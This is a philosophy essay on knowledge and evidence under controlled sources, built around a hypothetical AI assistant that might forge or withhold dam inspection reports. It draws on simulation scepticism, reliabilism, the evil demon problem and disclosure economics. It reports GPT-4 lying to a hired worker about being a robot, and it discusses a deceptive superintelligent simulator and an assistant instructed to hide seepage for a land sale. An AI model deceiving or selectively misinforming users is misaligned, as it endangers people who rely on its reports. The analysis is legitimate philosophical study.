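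In Kraft's scenario, an alien species limits its population by lottery. The losers' brains go into vats, and a training session then falsifies all their factual memories but leaves their concepts and reasoning intact. One of them now has exactly the experiences of a person on Earth. It can wonder whether it is a brain in a vat, because it had real contact with brains before its capture. But it can't use anything it remembers about brains, vats or kidnappers as evidence, since all of that is false and real brains might, for example, be blue and weigh twenty pounds.

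One objection is that such thorough changes would create a new person, who never had contact with brains. Kraft answers that people inherit words from one another all the time, so the new person could inherit them from the old one. Another objection is that the victim's words would immediately stop referring to what they used to. Kraft points out that someone can refer to Churchill even if all her beliefs about him come from false memories and she has just moved to a place where people use the name for a local jazz singer. A third possible objection is that a person can refer only to things she is able to learn about, but a man with dementia can still refer to a dead aunt by name after forgetting everything he knew about her.

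Kraft does accept one limit on sceptical hypotheses, that the victim must still be able to reason. He excludes a robot that receives all its beliefs over WiFi, including its beliefs about why it holds them, because anyone who suspected that she was such a robot would have to distrust the suspicion too. In his alien hypothesis, the victim can still reason. He cites experiments on mice as evidence that memories can be altered.

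Kraft has a strong case that Putnam's argument does not rule out his scenario. The alteration has to be nearly total, though, because any memory left intact might count as evidence against it. A sceptic needs an alteration that large to undermine every belief about the world, but a system could mislead the woman about one dam with a much smaller one. It could remove her memory of a damp patch she noticed last spring, and she would have no reason to look for the gap.

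### A real world made to deceive

Schneider raises another objection to Chalmers's view in *Illusory world skepticism* (2024). She accepts that simulated objects are real but argues that people who have lived among them all their lives could still be badly deceived. She imagines Pandora, a superintelligent AI that creates a world to mislead everyone in it. Pandora gives it a fake history, an invented religion and laws of nature unlike those of her own world, and she adds AIs that spread disinformation on its internet. Schneider calls a world illusory if its architect deliberately sets out to deceive on a large scale. A climate simulation is not illusory in this sense, because the scientists who build it are trying to represent the climate accurately.

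In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, Chalmers (2024) replies that someone can intend to deceive people without succeeding. If the machines in *The Matrix* meant to trick people into believing in tables, they failed, because the people in the simulation have digital tables. He makes the same point about Pandora's laws. Her creatures' beliefs are mainly about the world they live in, and those laws hold there. They would be mistaken only if they thought the same laws held outside. Chalmers has no clear picture of how a simulator could deceive people about everything, but he finds it easy to see how one could deceive them about many particular matters, since people already do this to one another.

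This reply is convincing about laws but less so about history. Pandora's laws hold because her computer applies them. If she fills the libraries with accounts of a war that the computer never simulated, the war did not happen in her creatures' world, and any belief that it did is false.

Chalmers gives a partial answer in reply to Eric Schwitzgebel, who suggests that a simulation might contain a single city surrounded by a false screen. Residents who travelled beyond it would vanish and come back with false memories of the trip. Chalmers replies that the detail would have to come from somewhere. If he remembers a long video call with someone in California, something must have produced the other half of the conversation, which would require a nearly full simulation of that person. The same applies to everyone that person talks about, so the simulators would soon need billions of people. A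 sufficiently detailed fake of the outside world is therefore close to being a world. Even so, Chalmers puts the chance that we are in a small simulation, if we are in a simulation at all, at one in ten or higher. His answer also works best for people who can be questioned, because forging an old inspection log takes only a few pages of plausible numbers.

### Whether a deceptive simulator is a serious possibility

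Schneider is most concerned with what she calls serious epistemic threats, which are sceptical hypotheses that are either likely or, though unlikely, too well grounded to dismiss as remote fiction. The definition is useful because it doesn't assume that knowledge requires certainty. She argues that, if Bostrom's argument is correct, a deceptive simulation is such a threat, though she allows that its probability "may not even reach ten percent".

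Schneider first argues that a simulator would probably be an AI. Any technological civilisation elsewhere is likely to be far older than ours, perhaps by billions of years. Some astrobiologists expect such civilisations to merge with their machines or give way to them within a few centuries of developing radio. Schneider doubts that this is inevitable, but she expects the most advanced civilisations to have made this change, because software is easy to copy, modify and back up. She adds that simulating a quantum world on this scale would take a quantum computer so capable that it would be superintelligent.

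She then argues that such an AI might well be deceptive. Researchers struggle to explain why current models behave as they do, and some models have lied. In one test, GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, hired a worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a visual impairment.

Chalmers finds the first stage quite plausible, although it generalises from a single civilisation. Schneider answers that ours is the only one we can learn from, which is true, but that doesn't make one case strong evidence. The second stage is weaker. GPT-4 lied because it needed something from the worker, whereas an AI that runs an entire world already controls everything in it, so it is unclear what it would gain by deceiving the inhabitants. Chalmers adds that a system this advanced may have overcome the bias and misinformation of present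 systems. He concedes that observation supports Schneider, because the world contains a great deal of bias and misinformation.

Her argument also has the problem that Birch found in Bostrom's. She uses astronomy and physics to work out what the simulator is like, but if the simulator has faked the laws and the history, then astronomy and physics may provide no evidence about the world outside. She infers from the quantum behaviour of matter that the computer must be a quantum computer, but then suggests that the architect may have chosen such strange laws to fool people.

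The probability of a deceptive simulation may be very small in any case. Peter Godfrey-Smith doubts that simulated people would be conscious and that anyone would want to create many of them. Chalmers replies that even a doubter should allow a 10 per cent chance of being wrong on each point, which leaves a 1 per cent chance that most humanlike beings are simulated. If a tenth of that probability is assigned to deceptive simulators, their probability is one in a thousand. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how far Schneider's threat depends on first accepting Bostrom's argument. The assistant in the dam case meets Schneider's definition without that argument, because the woman knows that the assistant exists and can forge a report.

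### Lies about one dam

Putnam's and Chalmers's arguments support the woman's general picture of the world, but not her belief that this particular dam is sound. Suppose again that she has spent her whole life in a stable simulation. Putnam and Chalmers would say that she has mostly true beliefs about dams, rivers and concrete as they exist there. But the system can still show her a clean report when the simulated dam has a crack. Her belief that the dam is sound would then be false by the standards of her own world, and her house would flood.

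They also assume that the system does not interfere with her mind. Chalmers treats direct control of perception, memory or reasoning as a separate sceptical problem, which can arise with or without a simulation. He thinks doubts about one's own reasoning are particularly hard to answer.

These arguments do not protect her when the assistant's control is less complete, either. If it controls only her news, messages and images, she still lives in the town where she learned her words, and she is still thinking about the concrete dam. The theory of reference does not rule out the assistant deceiving her about the dam, as a dishonest engineer could.

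## Whether knowledge depends on how the system actually behaves

Suppose that the dam is sound, and that the assistant controls the woman's news, messages and images but nothing else. In one version of the case, the assistant honestly passes on a report from engineers who inspected the dam last month and found no fault. In the other, nobody inspected the dam, and the assistant made up an identical report, as it would have done if the wall had been cracked. In both versions, everything feels the same to her and she correctly believes that the dam is sound. Does she know it in the honest version?

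Externalists say she can, because knowledge depends partly on what the assistant actually does. Internalists say she is equally justified in both versions, because she has the same things to go on. These answers are compatible so far, since someone can be an externalist about knowledge and an internalist about justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* separates the two debates.

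### Reliability, sensitivity and safety

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it is reliable, meaning that it mostly produces true beliefs. Alvin Goldman's 1979 version also requires that the person has no other reliable process available that would have led her to give up the belief. On the figures used earlier, a clean report from honest inspectors is right about 97 per cent of the time, so believing an honest assistant's clean reports is a reliable process.

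Two other conditions concern what would have happened if things had been different. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false, which is Nozick's test. A belief is safe if she could not easily have been wrong, meaning that the belief is true in any slightly different situation where she forms it in the same way.

In the honest version, the woman's belief can be both sensitive and safe. It is sensitive if, had there been a crack, the engineers would have found it and the assistant would have told her. It is safe if no small change would have made the assistant lie or the engineers miss a fault.

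Sensitivity and safety give different results for her belief that the assistant is not deceiving her. The belief is insensitive, because a deceptive assistant would have hidden the deception. But it may be safe, if the assistant could not easily have been deceptive. Nozick would therefore say she can know the dam is sound without knowing that the assistant is not deceiving her, whereas someone who requires only safety can say she knows both.

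In the dishonest version her belief is insensitive, but the other two conditions are too easy to meet. Suppose 99 in every 100 dams are sound. An assistant that clears every dam is then right 99 per cent of the time, although its reports carry no information, since their likelihood ratio is 1. And if this dam is so solid that it could hardly have cracked, her belief is also safe. Requiring sensitivity would exclude this case, but it would also exclude ordinary knowledge, as in the lemonade example.

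Defenders of safety can ask instead whether she could easily have formed some other false belief in the same way, for example about the bridge downstream. Reliabilists can describe the process more narrowly, but they then need a principle for choosing the description. Madison (2021), in *Reliabilists Should Still Fear the Demon*, distinguishes three things a reliabilist has to specify: which process to assess, over what period, and in which circumstances. An assistant might be accurate about the weather for six years and falsify only warnings that would make her move house. Believing its reports in general is then reliable, but believing its reports about danger is not. If it began falsifying the warnings this spring, reliability also depends on how far back one counts.

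### A power that the system never uses

The honest assistant could have forged the report. Goldman's best-known example, from his 1976 paper on relevant alternatives, helps show whether that alone means she lacks knowledge. Henry is driving through the countryside and sees a barn. The barn is real, but he doesn't know that the district is full of papier-mâché facades that look exactly like barns from the road. Goldman thought most people would deny that Henry knows it is a barn, because any of the facades would have fooled him.

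Safety explains the verdict that Henry lacks knowledge, since he could easily have been wrong. Not everyone accepts that verdict. Ernest Sosa calls a belief apt if it is true because of the believer's competence, as an archer's shot may hit the target because of her skill. Henry's ability to recognise barns worked as it normally does, and Sosa allowed that he has a basic kind of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that other philosophers deny that Henry has knowledge but think the fact that the building is a barn may still be part of his evidence.

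The closest parallel in the dam case is a woman with the only honest assistant in a valley where all the others forge reports. Someone who watches a genuine recording in an archive full of fakes faces the same problem. An unused power to deceive is different. Suppose nobody has put up any facades, but a landowner has the materials for them in a warehouse and would never use them. It would be strange to say that these materials stop Henry from knowing that he sees a barn. Now suppose the landowner tossed a coin last night to decide whether to replace every barn with a facade, and the barns survived. The district still has no fakes, but Henry could easily have been looking at one.

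The same distinction applies to two assistants with identical access to the woman's messages. One passes on whatever the engineers send, and nothing that its makers or anyone else might realistically do would change that. The other's makers drafted an instruction to hide any seepage until a land sale had gone through, and a manager cancelled it an hour before it was due to take effect. The winter was wet, so seepage could easily have begun. Neither assistant has ever lied, and both deliver the same genuine report. If knowledge requires safety, only the owner of the first assistant knows that the dam is sound.

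A clean record is therefore not enough. An assistant might have been honest for six years only because lying would have brought it no advantage. If one ordinary event, such as the land sale, would have made it lie, a belief that relies on the assistant is not safe.

Evidence that another party controls can still support knowledge, depending on what that party would do. Goldman once considered a stricter condition, that only reliability in environments nobody manipulates counts towards justification. Graham replies in *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40* that if a benevolent God designed the world so that human perception is accurate, this would hardly show that people know nothing. People also manipulate their surroundings whenever they turn on a light, and they do not lose their justification for what they then see. Descartes ended up relying on a God who controlled everything but would never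 deceive him, and if he was right about God, that control did not prevent him from having knowledge.

### What changes when she learns of the power

So far we have supposed that the woman does not know what the assistant can do. John Pollock's standard example shows what happens when a person learns something of this kind. A visitor to a factory sees a widget that looks red and believes it is red. Then someone tells him that red lights are shining on it. This removes his reason for thinking the widget is red, because a white widget would look the same under those lights, but it does not show that the widget is some other colour.

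Pollock called this an undercutting defeater, in contrast to a rebutting defeater, which is evidence that the belief is false. The woman has a rebutting defeater if her cousin tells her face to face that the wall is leaking, and an undercutting one if she reads in the contract that the assistant can rewrite any report.

Undercutting depends on what a person has reason to believe, whereas the threat in the barn case depends on what is actually there. If the facades threaten Henry's knowledge, they do so even though he doesn't know about them. The visitor loses his justification even if the lights are ordinary white ones and his informant was joking. Similarly, a false but credible rumour about forged reports could undermine the woman's belief even if her assistant was honest.

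The visitor learns that the red lights are on, whereas she learns from the contract only that the assistant could falsify the report. She is more like a visitor who hears that the factory has red lamps that are sometimes on. His remaining confidence should depend on how often the lamps are on, and hers on how likely this assistant is to lie. She could also regain her justification if she visited an engineer in person and the engineer confirmed the report. That would defeat her defeater, just as the visitor's would be defeated if he learned that the lamps were off when he looked.

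The honest assistant's reports are as accurate after the woman reads the contract as they were before, and her belief may still be sensitive and safe. A reliabilist can still use Goldman's further condition to agree that she is no longer justified, because she could think about the contract, which is a reliable way to form a view about the report, and doing so would make her stop believing the report outright. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio has defended a more radical externalist position, on which a person who ignores such a warning may still know, although it is unreasonable for her to keep believing. On that view, the woman could know that the dam is sound and still deserve criticism for being so sure.

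### The deceived woman and her undeceived twin

Internalists have a powerful objection to reliabilism that concerns people who have had no warning. Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen published it in 1983, and Cohen developed it in *Justification and Truth* (1984). Imagine two women who have always had the same experiences, apparent memories and habits of reasoning. One lives in an ordinary world. A demon deceives the other about everything outside her mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* sets out the argument in three steps:

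1. The deceived woman is no less justified in her beliefs than her twin.
2. The processes that produce the deceived woman's beliefs are wholly unreliable.
3. Therefore a belief can be justified even if the process that produced it is not reliable.

Descartes used his demon to raise the question of whether anyone knows anything. Cohen's argument starts from the assumption that the undeceived twin knows a great deal and the deceived woman does not. The question is only whether the deceived woman is reasonable. She weighs her evidence as carefully as her twin does, and it is hard to say where her reasoning goes wrong. Cohen wrote that a believer who responds properly to the available evidence "is not to be held responsible for circumstances beyond his ken".

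*The demon that makes us go mental* (Egeland, 2018) makes the argument without a demon, using two collectors of ancient artefacts. Claire clearly remembers her sellers as honest, but many of them are swindlers, and her Viking ring is a replica. Blaire has the same apparent memories, but her sellers were honest and her ring is genuine. Egeland argues that the two are equally justified in believing that their rings date from the Viking Age. He explains this by mentalism, the view that justification depends only on mental states a person could be in whether or not they are accurate, such as seeming to remember something.

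Claire closely resembles a woman who trusts a dishonest assistant and has never heard that it can forge reports. But mentalism is a stronger conclusion than the example requires. Egeland reports Clayton Littlejohn's point that two people can both be justified in a belief without having the same reasons for it. The fact that Blaire's seller really was trustworthy might give her an additional reason. We can accept that neither collector is foolish and leave open whether their reasons are equally good.

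### Attempts to repair reliabilism

Some reliabilists simply deny that the deceived woman's beliefs are justified. Most have tried to change the theory so that they are.

Goldman proposed in 1986 that the process need only be reliable in normal worlds, meaning possible worlds that fit our general beliefs about the actual one. We believe that perception is generally accurate, so perception is reliable in normal worlds and the demon's victim is justified in trusting it. Goldman gave up the proposal two years later. It was unclear whose beliefs determine what is normal, or which of them. He also imagined beings who accurately detect their surroundings by clairvoyance waves. Their clairvoyance would not work in a world like ours, so on this theory their beliefs are unjustified, even though they see by it as well as we see by light. Pollock and Joseph Cruz objected that the theory does not require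 our general beliefs to be justified. If everyone in the woman's country believed without grounds that assistants never lie, then a normal world would be one in which assistants never lie, and on this theory she would be justified in trusting a dishonest one.

Brad Majors and Sarah Sawyer proposed instead that the process must be reliable in a person's home world, meaning the surroundings that gave her thoughts their content. Their proposal uses the idea behind Putnam's argument that someone who had always lived in a vat would not have our thoughts. But it has an awkward result if the deception starts late. Suppose a demon takes over a woman's senses when she is thirty. She is as reasonable as she was before, and on the home-world view she is still justified, because her habits of perception were reliable where she acquired them. But she would be wrong to infer from being justified that those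 habits are still reliable.

Tyler Burge holds the related view that perception must be reliable in the normal circumstances that explain how it came to represent things as it does. Graham thinks that this view gives the right results, including for the clairvoyant beings, but that Burge has not explained why reliability in one place should justify beliefs in another. He compares this to Scottish banknotes, which are not worth anything in a New Jersey café just because they would buy coffee in Glasgow. His own account appeals to function, in the sense in which the heart's function is to pump blood and not to make a rhythmic noise. That account may suit perception, which has a long natural history, but it is harder to apply to a news assistant, whose makers may have designed it to keep people calm.

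Other reliabilists distinguish two kinds of justification. In 1988 Goldman called a belief strongly justified if it comes from a reliable process, and weakly justified if the process is unreliable but the person is blameless. On this view, the deceived woman's beliefs are weakly justified and her twin's are strongly justified. Laurence BonJour objected that the deceived woman seems just as justified as her twin. A brainwashed person may also be blameless, but the deceived woman seems to have more in her favour than blamelessness.

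Kent Bach and Mylan Engel distinguished between a justified believer and a justified belief. On their view, the deceived woman is justified in believing that the dam is sound, because she has done nothing wrong, but her belief is not justified. This fits the way people talk about a careful engineer who gets a wrong result from a faulty instrument. Critics reply that this combination is impossible, because if a person is justified in believing something, her belief is justified.

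In *A New Response to the New Evil Demon Problem*, Baysan (2017) argues that the original theory needs no repair. Reliability is a disposition, like fragility, and a thing can have a disposition without ever displaying it. A vase is still fragile even if a sorcerer casts a spell to protect it every time someone knocks it over. Likewise, Lily, a truthful woman, remains reliable even if a villain controls her actions and makes her lie whenever she speaks. Perception could therefore remain reliable even if the demon makes every perceptual belief false.

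Madison objects that a vase is not fragile if it could not possibly break, and that the demon might exist in every possible situation where its victims use their senses. He adds that a vase is fragile because of what it is made of, whereas the reliability of a process depends on the surroundings in which people use it. That seems right for the assistant too. If someone has forced an honest assistant to lie in every report, it may still be disposed to tell the truth, but the woman can't learn anything about the dam from that disposition.

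### Whether the deceived woman has the same evidence

Kelly (2025), in *The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence*, rejects part of Williamson's theory that evidence is knowledge, but considers it the best theory available. On this theory, the woman has more evidence in the honest version, because there she can know what the engineers found. The theory also fits the way people use the word "evidence". Climate scientists cite the retreat of glaciers as evidence, and a prosecutor cites the defendant's DNA on the murder weapon, although nobody learns either fact just by looking. It also explains how people can share evidence, since jurors can all have the fact about the DNA but can't have one another's private experiences.

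A demon's victim knows almost nothing about the world, so she seems to have no evidence for most of what she believes. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Williamson replied that she still knows how things appear to her, and that this knowledge can support her false beliefs. Kelly objects that people rarely form beliefs about appearances. He imagines two victims who both falsely believe that there is a red wall in front of them. One also believes that there appears to be a red wall, while the other never thinks about appearances. If knowledge requires belief, only the first has evidence, but the second seems no less rational.

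Williamson's reply works better for the woman in the dam case, because the assistant does not control her eyes. In both versions she knows that her screen shows a report clearing the dam. That is a fact about the world, and it is some evidence that the dam is sound if she has good reason to think such reports are usually genuine.

Kelly compares the demon to a murderer who frames a butler. The murderer arranges for investigators to find the butler's fingerprints on the weapon, his DNA at the scene and suspicious searches on his computer. He relies on the investigators to respond rationally to this evidence. If they formed their beliefs out of prejudice, planting evidence would be pointless, and he would do better to draw attention to the butler's ethnicity. When they conclude that the butler is guilty, their belief is false but rational. Kelly thinks the demon does the same thing on a larger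 scale, so its victims also have evidence and are rational.

The comparison makes it plausible that deceived people can be rational, but it does not show that they have evidence beyond what they know. The investigators know that the butler's fingerprints are on the weapon, while the demon's victim has no such facts. An assistant that passed on eight genuine inspections and held back two bad ones would mislead people about the dam in the same way the investigators were misled, with true evidence.

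Kelly argues separately that evidence includes both what people know and what they experience. If he has a headache, the pain itself seems to justify his belief that he has one, rather than some further fact that he knows. But if pain can justify a belief directly, a visual experience should be able to do so too, even in someone who has no beliefs about appearances.

If the deceived woman's evidence is enough to make her beliefs rational, why insist that her twin has more? Kelly answers that additional evidence may make the difference between a rational belief and knowledge. Scientists who know that glaciers are retreating can know that the planet is warming. If they had only appearances to go on, their belief that it is warming might be reasonable and true, but it would probably not be knowledge. Similarly, the woman has a reasonable, true belief in both versions of the dam case, but she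 can know what the engineers found only in the honest one.

Kelly's argument will not persuade anyone who thinks that deceived people are merely excused for their beliefs rather than justified in them. *Finding Excuses for J=K* (2022) discusses the view that a belief is justified only if it is knowledge, using the example of two museum visitors. Mary sees a perfect replica of a piece of Victorian jewellery because the staff, fearing a robbery, have put the original away. Mark visits a few days later and sees the original. On this view, Mark's belief that the piece is Victorian is justified and Mary's is not, although nobody would blame her.

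Williamson supports this view by distinguishing three norms. The primary norm is to believe only what one knows. The secondary norm is to be disposed to follow the primary norm, and the tertiary norm is to do what someone with that disposition would do in the circumstances. Mary satisfies the tertiary norm, since any careful visitor would have believed the same. Williamson thinks this excuses her belief but does not justify it, partly because he thinks some people satisfy the tertiary norm while holding clearly unjustified beliefs. Dykstra, in *What is the tertiary norm of belief?*, replies that those people do not satisfy the norm once we state it carefully, so Williamson needs another reason to deny that satisfying it justifies a belief.

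Kelly accepts that some people have excuses for irrational beliefs, but denies that the demon's victims are among them. Someone who confidently believes a scientific hypothesis without any evidence is irrational, but the victims believe what everything available to them supports. Legal philosophers similarly disagree about whether someone who uses force against a merely apparent attacker has a justification or only an excuse.

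### Where the two sides disagree

Part of this dispute is about words. Suppose the dam fails, and a public inquiry asks whether a woman who told her neighbours it was sound had been careless. If the forged report was perfect and she had no warning about the assistant, she was not. The inquiry also asks whether her word was a good source of information about the dam, and it plainly was not. Internalists usually have the first question in mind when they discuss justification, and reliabilists the second. Cohen acknowledged this in 1984 when he let reliabilists keep the word "justified", as long as they agreed that reasonableness was what epistemologists had been interested in.

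But some disagreements would remain even if everyone used the words the same way. One is whether a person can know something through a source that she has no reason to trust. BonJour described Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant with no evidence that he has this power, who finds himself believing that the President is in New York. Norman seems unjustified. Amia Srinivasan replied with the example of Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent who leaves a friendly dinner convinced that her host is racist. She cannot say why, but she has unconsciously picked up subtle cues, and she is right. Srinivasan thinks that Nour knows and is justified. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, externalists can also agree with BonJour about Norman, by requiring both reliability and something on the believer's side. Neither example helps the case for a woman who has read the contract,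 because unlike Norman and Nour, she has a reason to distrust her source.

The two sides also disagree about how confident the woman should be. If people should match their confidence to their evidence, and she has more evidence in the honest version, then she should be surer that the dam is sound in that version than in the other, even though she can't tell which one she is in. Nicholas Silins finds this consequence of Williamson's view odd. Many philosophers also hold that people should assert only what they know. Under that rule, she may tell her neighbours that the dam is sound if her assistant is honest but not if it is dishonest, and again she couldn't tell from her experience whether she was following the rule.

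Internalists such as Michael Huemer take this as a reason to reject externalism about justification. He argues that if two situations seem the same to someone in every relevant respect, it can't be rational for her to believe something in one and suspend judgement in the other. Externalists answer that every rule applies under some condition, and people can fail to notice whether the condition holds. For example, someone can accept that she should not go to bed angry but fail to realise that she is angry. Williamson argues that people can fail to notice even facts about their own minds, so internalism would not provide perfect guidance either.

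That reply is fair, but the woman's difficulty is much greater than failing to notice her own mood. An externalist can tell her that if her assistant is honest and could not easily have been dishonest, then she was in a position to know the dam was sound even before she read the contract. She cannot find out whether the assistant is honest in this way by thinking harder about its report. Someone with independent access to the assistant and to its makers' instructions might be able to find out.

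## What a rational person can infer from controlled evidence

The woman below the dam cannot tell whether her assistant is honest by rereading its report, but she can estimate how likely it is to be honest and weigh the report accordingly. People routinely do this with sources that have something to gain. A house buyer, for example, notices when the estate agent mentions the new roof and when the agent says nothing about the boiler.

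On this approach, her evidence is that this assistant showed her a clean report. Whether it shows her one depends on the state of the dam and on its rule for choosing what to show her, which in turn depends on what its makers built it to achieve. So she cannot work out the report's likelihood ratio without some idea of that rule.

### A system that selects but never lies

Suppose the assistant can withhold reports but cannot forge them. She then reads filtered evidence, which is true evidence that someone chose for the conclusion it supports. According to *Filtered Evidence*, an entry on the rationality discussion site LessWrong, such evidence may be highly misleading but can still be useful to a careful reader.

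In *The Bottom Line*, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Various signs are imperfect evidence of which box it is. For instance, boxes with diamonds are more likely to have a blue stamp. The owner of box B outbids the owner of box A to hire a clever arguer, who writes "box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a sheet of paper. He then fills the space above with every sign that favours box B and leaves out every sign that favours box A. His conclusion is evidence of who paid more, and he would have written it whatever the signs were. A curious person who listed all the signs on both boxes before writing an estimate would have reached a different estimate if the signs had been different.

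The blue stamp is still really there, though, and it still favours box B. If the listener simply adds up the true things she hears, an arguer with enough signs to choose from can make her believe whatever he likes. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, answers that she should take into account that he chose to mention the stamp, as well as the stamp itself. He imagines a coin that is equally likely to favour heads by two to one or tails by two to one. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky points out that the coin's probability of favouring heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report:

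- If the speaker had decided in advance to report those three flips whatever they showed, each head doubles the odds, and they are now 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads.
- If the speaker reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin favours tails.
- If the speaker names three heads whenever there are at least three to name, the listener learns only that there were at least three. A coin that favours heads almost always produces that many, but a coin that favours tails does so 70 per cent of the time, so the odds are only about 1.4 to 1 in favour of heads.

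The same thing can happen with inspection reports. Suppose that the inspectors are as accurate as in the first example, where a clean report multiplied the odds that the dam was sound by nine, and that they make mistakes independently. Each report of a fault then divides the odds by nine. The assistant passes on every clean report and nothing else, and the woman receives three. If there were three inspections, the results together multiply the odds by 729. If there were six, the other three found faults, and the odds are unchanged. If there were eight, the other five found faults, and the odds are divided by 81. She therefore needs to know how many inspections there were, and someone who has never seen the reports may be able to tell her.

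Selection also affects how strong each piece of evidence has to be to support a claim. *Biased information as anti-information* (2012), a page of notes on the writer Gwern's website, includes a calculation about a debater who presents his best four arguments. Arguments for true claims have an average strength of 1.05 and arguments for false claims 0.95, both with a standard deviation of 0.2. His four have strengths between 1.07 and 1.10. If he had no others, they would favour his claim by about 2.3 to 1. But if he picked them from ten, the other six must all have been weaker than 1.07, which is more likely if the claim is false. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.40, so four fairly good arguments count against the claim. If he picked them from only six, the ratio is 1.29, and they count slightly in its favour. An assistant that can search thousands of documents for reassuring ones should therefore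 be able to find very strong evidence, and if it can't, the woman has reason to worry.

In a comment on his own post, Yudkowsky says that a listener's confidence should start at 50 per cent and rise with each point the clever arguer makes, because the listener doesn't know how many more there are. It should drop sharply when the arguer says "Therefore", because he has evidently run out of points. Another commenter adds that if lightning killed the arguer just after he announced his conclusion, the listener should stay very close to 50 per cent, because the arguer never had the chance to make his case. Likewise, if the woman's connection fails after the third report, she has little reason to think the assistant was hiding the rest.

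She also shouldn't ignore everything the assistant shows her just because the assistant selected it. Yudkowsky warns against using selection as an excuse to dismiss unwelcome arguments. Someone who already knows the best case for her own side learns nothing new when an opponent leaves it out, so she has to give the opponent's facts their full weight. Even when a very clever arguer points out that the sun is shining, that is still good evidence that it is daytime.

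### What silence reveals

Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) argue that, under certain conditions, a source that cannot lie also cannot hide anything. Both papers consider sellers who know more than buyers do about the quality of their products. Milgrom's salesman can withhold facts about his product but cannot misstate them, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or because the law forbids false advertising.

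Suppose an engineer has graded the dam from 1 (about to fail) to 5 (in perfect condition), and the woman considers each grade equally likely. The assistant can show her the certificate or say nothing, and its makers built it to give her the highest possible opinion of the dam. If she inferred nothing from silence, she would expect an average grade of 3, so an assistant with a 4 or a 5 would do better to show the certificate. She can work this out, so she takes silence to mean a 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2. But then an assistant with a 3 would also do better to show it. Silence now means a 1 or a 2, with an average of 1.5, so an assistant with a 2 would show it too. Silence can then only mean a 1, so she learns the grade whether or not the assistant shows her the certificate. Economists call this unravelling.

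Milgrom proves the general result without going grade by grade. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he will never make a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the full facts would. A rational buyer who understands his strategy is right on average, so if her opinion is never too low, it is never too high either. Milgrom calls her attitude "extreme skepticism", because she assumes the worst about anything the salesman leaves out. The same skepticism applies to vague claims, so if the assistant says that the dam's grade is "at least 2", the listener should conclude that it is 2.

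Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to hear only some of the facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and she assumes that the rest are no better than the worst she has heard. She isn't fooled, but she doesn't learn everything. A woman who has time to read only three of forty inspection reports is in the same position.

The full argument works only if the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. Milgrom acknowledges that, in effect, the buyer has to be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* (Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, 2016) shows that the source never reveals everything if the receiver does not know whether it has anything to reveal. In their example, a seller runs a test that usually shows the quality of his product but is sometimes inconclusive. He announces a good result but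 says nothing about a bad one, so the buyer cannot distinguish a seller with a bad result from one whose test was inconclusive. An uninformed seller cannot prove that he is uninformed. This is also true of sources in the model in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019), where they disclose only information that is favourable enough.

How much the woman should infer from silence depends on how often an honest search would find nothing. Suppose she is 80 per cent confident that the dam is sound, and that an inspection either gives the correct verdict or is inconclusive. If inspections are never inconclusive, silence means the dam is unsound. If they are inconclusive one time in ten, she will get silence in a tenth of the cases where the dam is sound and in every case where it is not, so her confidence should fall to about 29 per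 cent. If half of them are inconclusive, it should fall only to about 67 per cent. An assistant can therefore hide a bad verdict more easily if it can make her believe that inspections are often inconclusive.

Hummel and colleagues give the example of Alberto Gonzales, the US Attorney General, who testified to the Senate in 2007 about his dismissal of nine federal prosecutors. He told the senators 64 times in about four hours that he could not recall the answer. The senators may have suspected that he was pretending, but a witness who had really forgotten would give the same reply.

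The argument also requires a worst case for the receiver to assume. If there is no limit to how bad things could be, unravelling never reaches a final step, and Hummel and colleagues prove that full disclosure can fail even when the receiver knows that the source is informed. The receiver must also know which outcome is worst from the source's point of view. The woman reads silence as bad news because she thinks the makers want her to believe the dam is safe. In some cases Hummel and colleagues analyse, a source with different preferences discloses only moderate findings and hides both extremes. If the assistant's makers wanted her to be neither complacent nor alarmed, silence could mean that the dam was in excellent condition or about to fail.

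### Persuading someone who knows the method

A source can also influence her by deciding what evidence there will be. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, ask whether this can work on a perfectly rational person who knows exactly what the source is doing. They imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge who wants the correct verdict. Both initially believe there is a 30 per cent chance that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor decides which forensic tests to order, which witnesses to call and how else to investigate, but the law requires him to report the full outcome.

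If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge always acquits, because innocence is more likely than guilt. If his investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts 30 per cent of the time. He gets the most convictions from an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it points to all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent, and it clears the other 40. When the evidence points to guilt, the judge therefore knows that the defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent. The model assumes that she convicts when the chances are equal, so she convicts 60 per cent of the time, even though she knows that only 30 per cent of defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

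The prosecutor has not changed the judge's average belief. The judge thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of guilt in 60 per cent of cases and no chance in the other 40 per cent, which averages 30 per cent, where she began. Kartik and colleagues describe this as a fundamental property of Bayesian reasoning. A person who expected the next piece of evidence to make her more confident, on average, would already have a reason to be more confident. Any method that sometimes makes the judge more suspicious must therefore make her less suspicious at other times.

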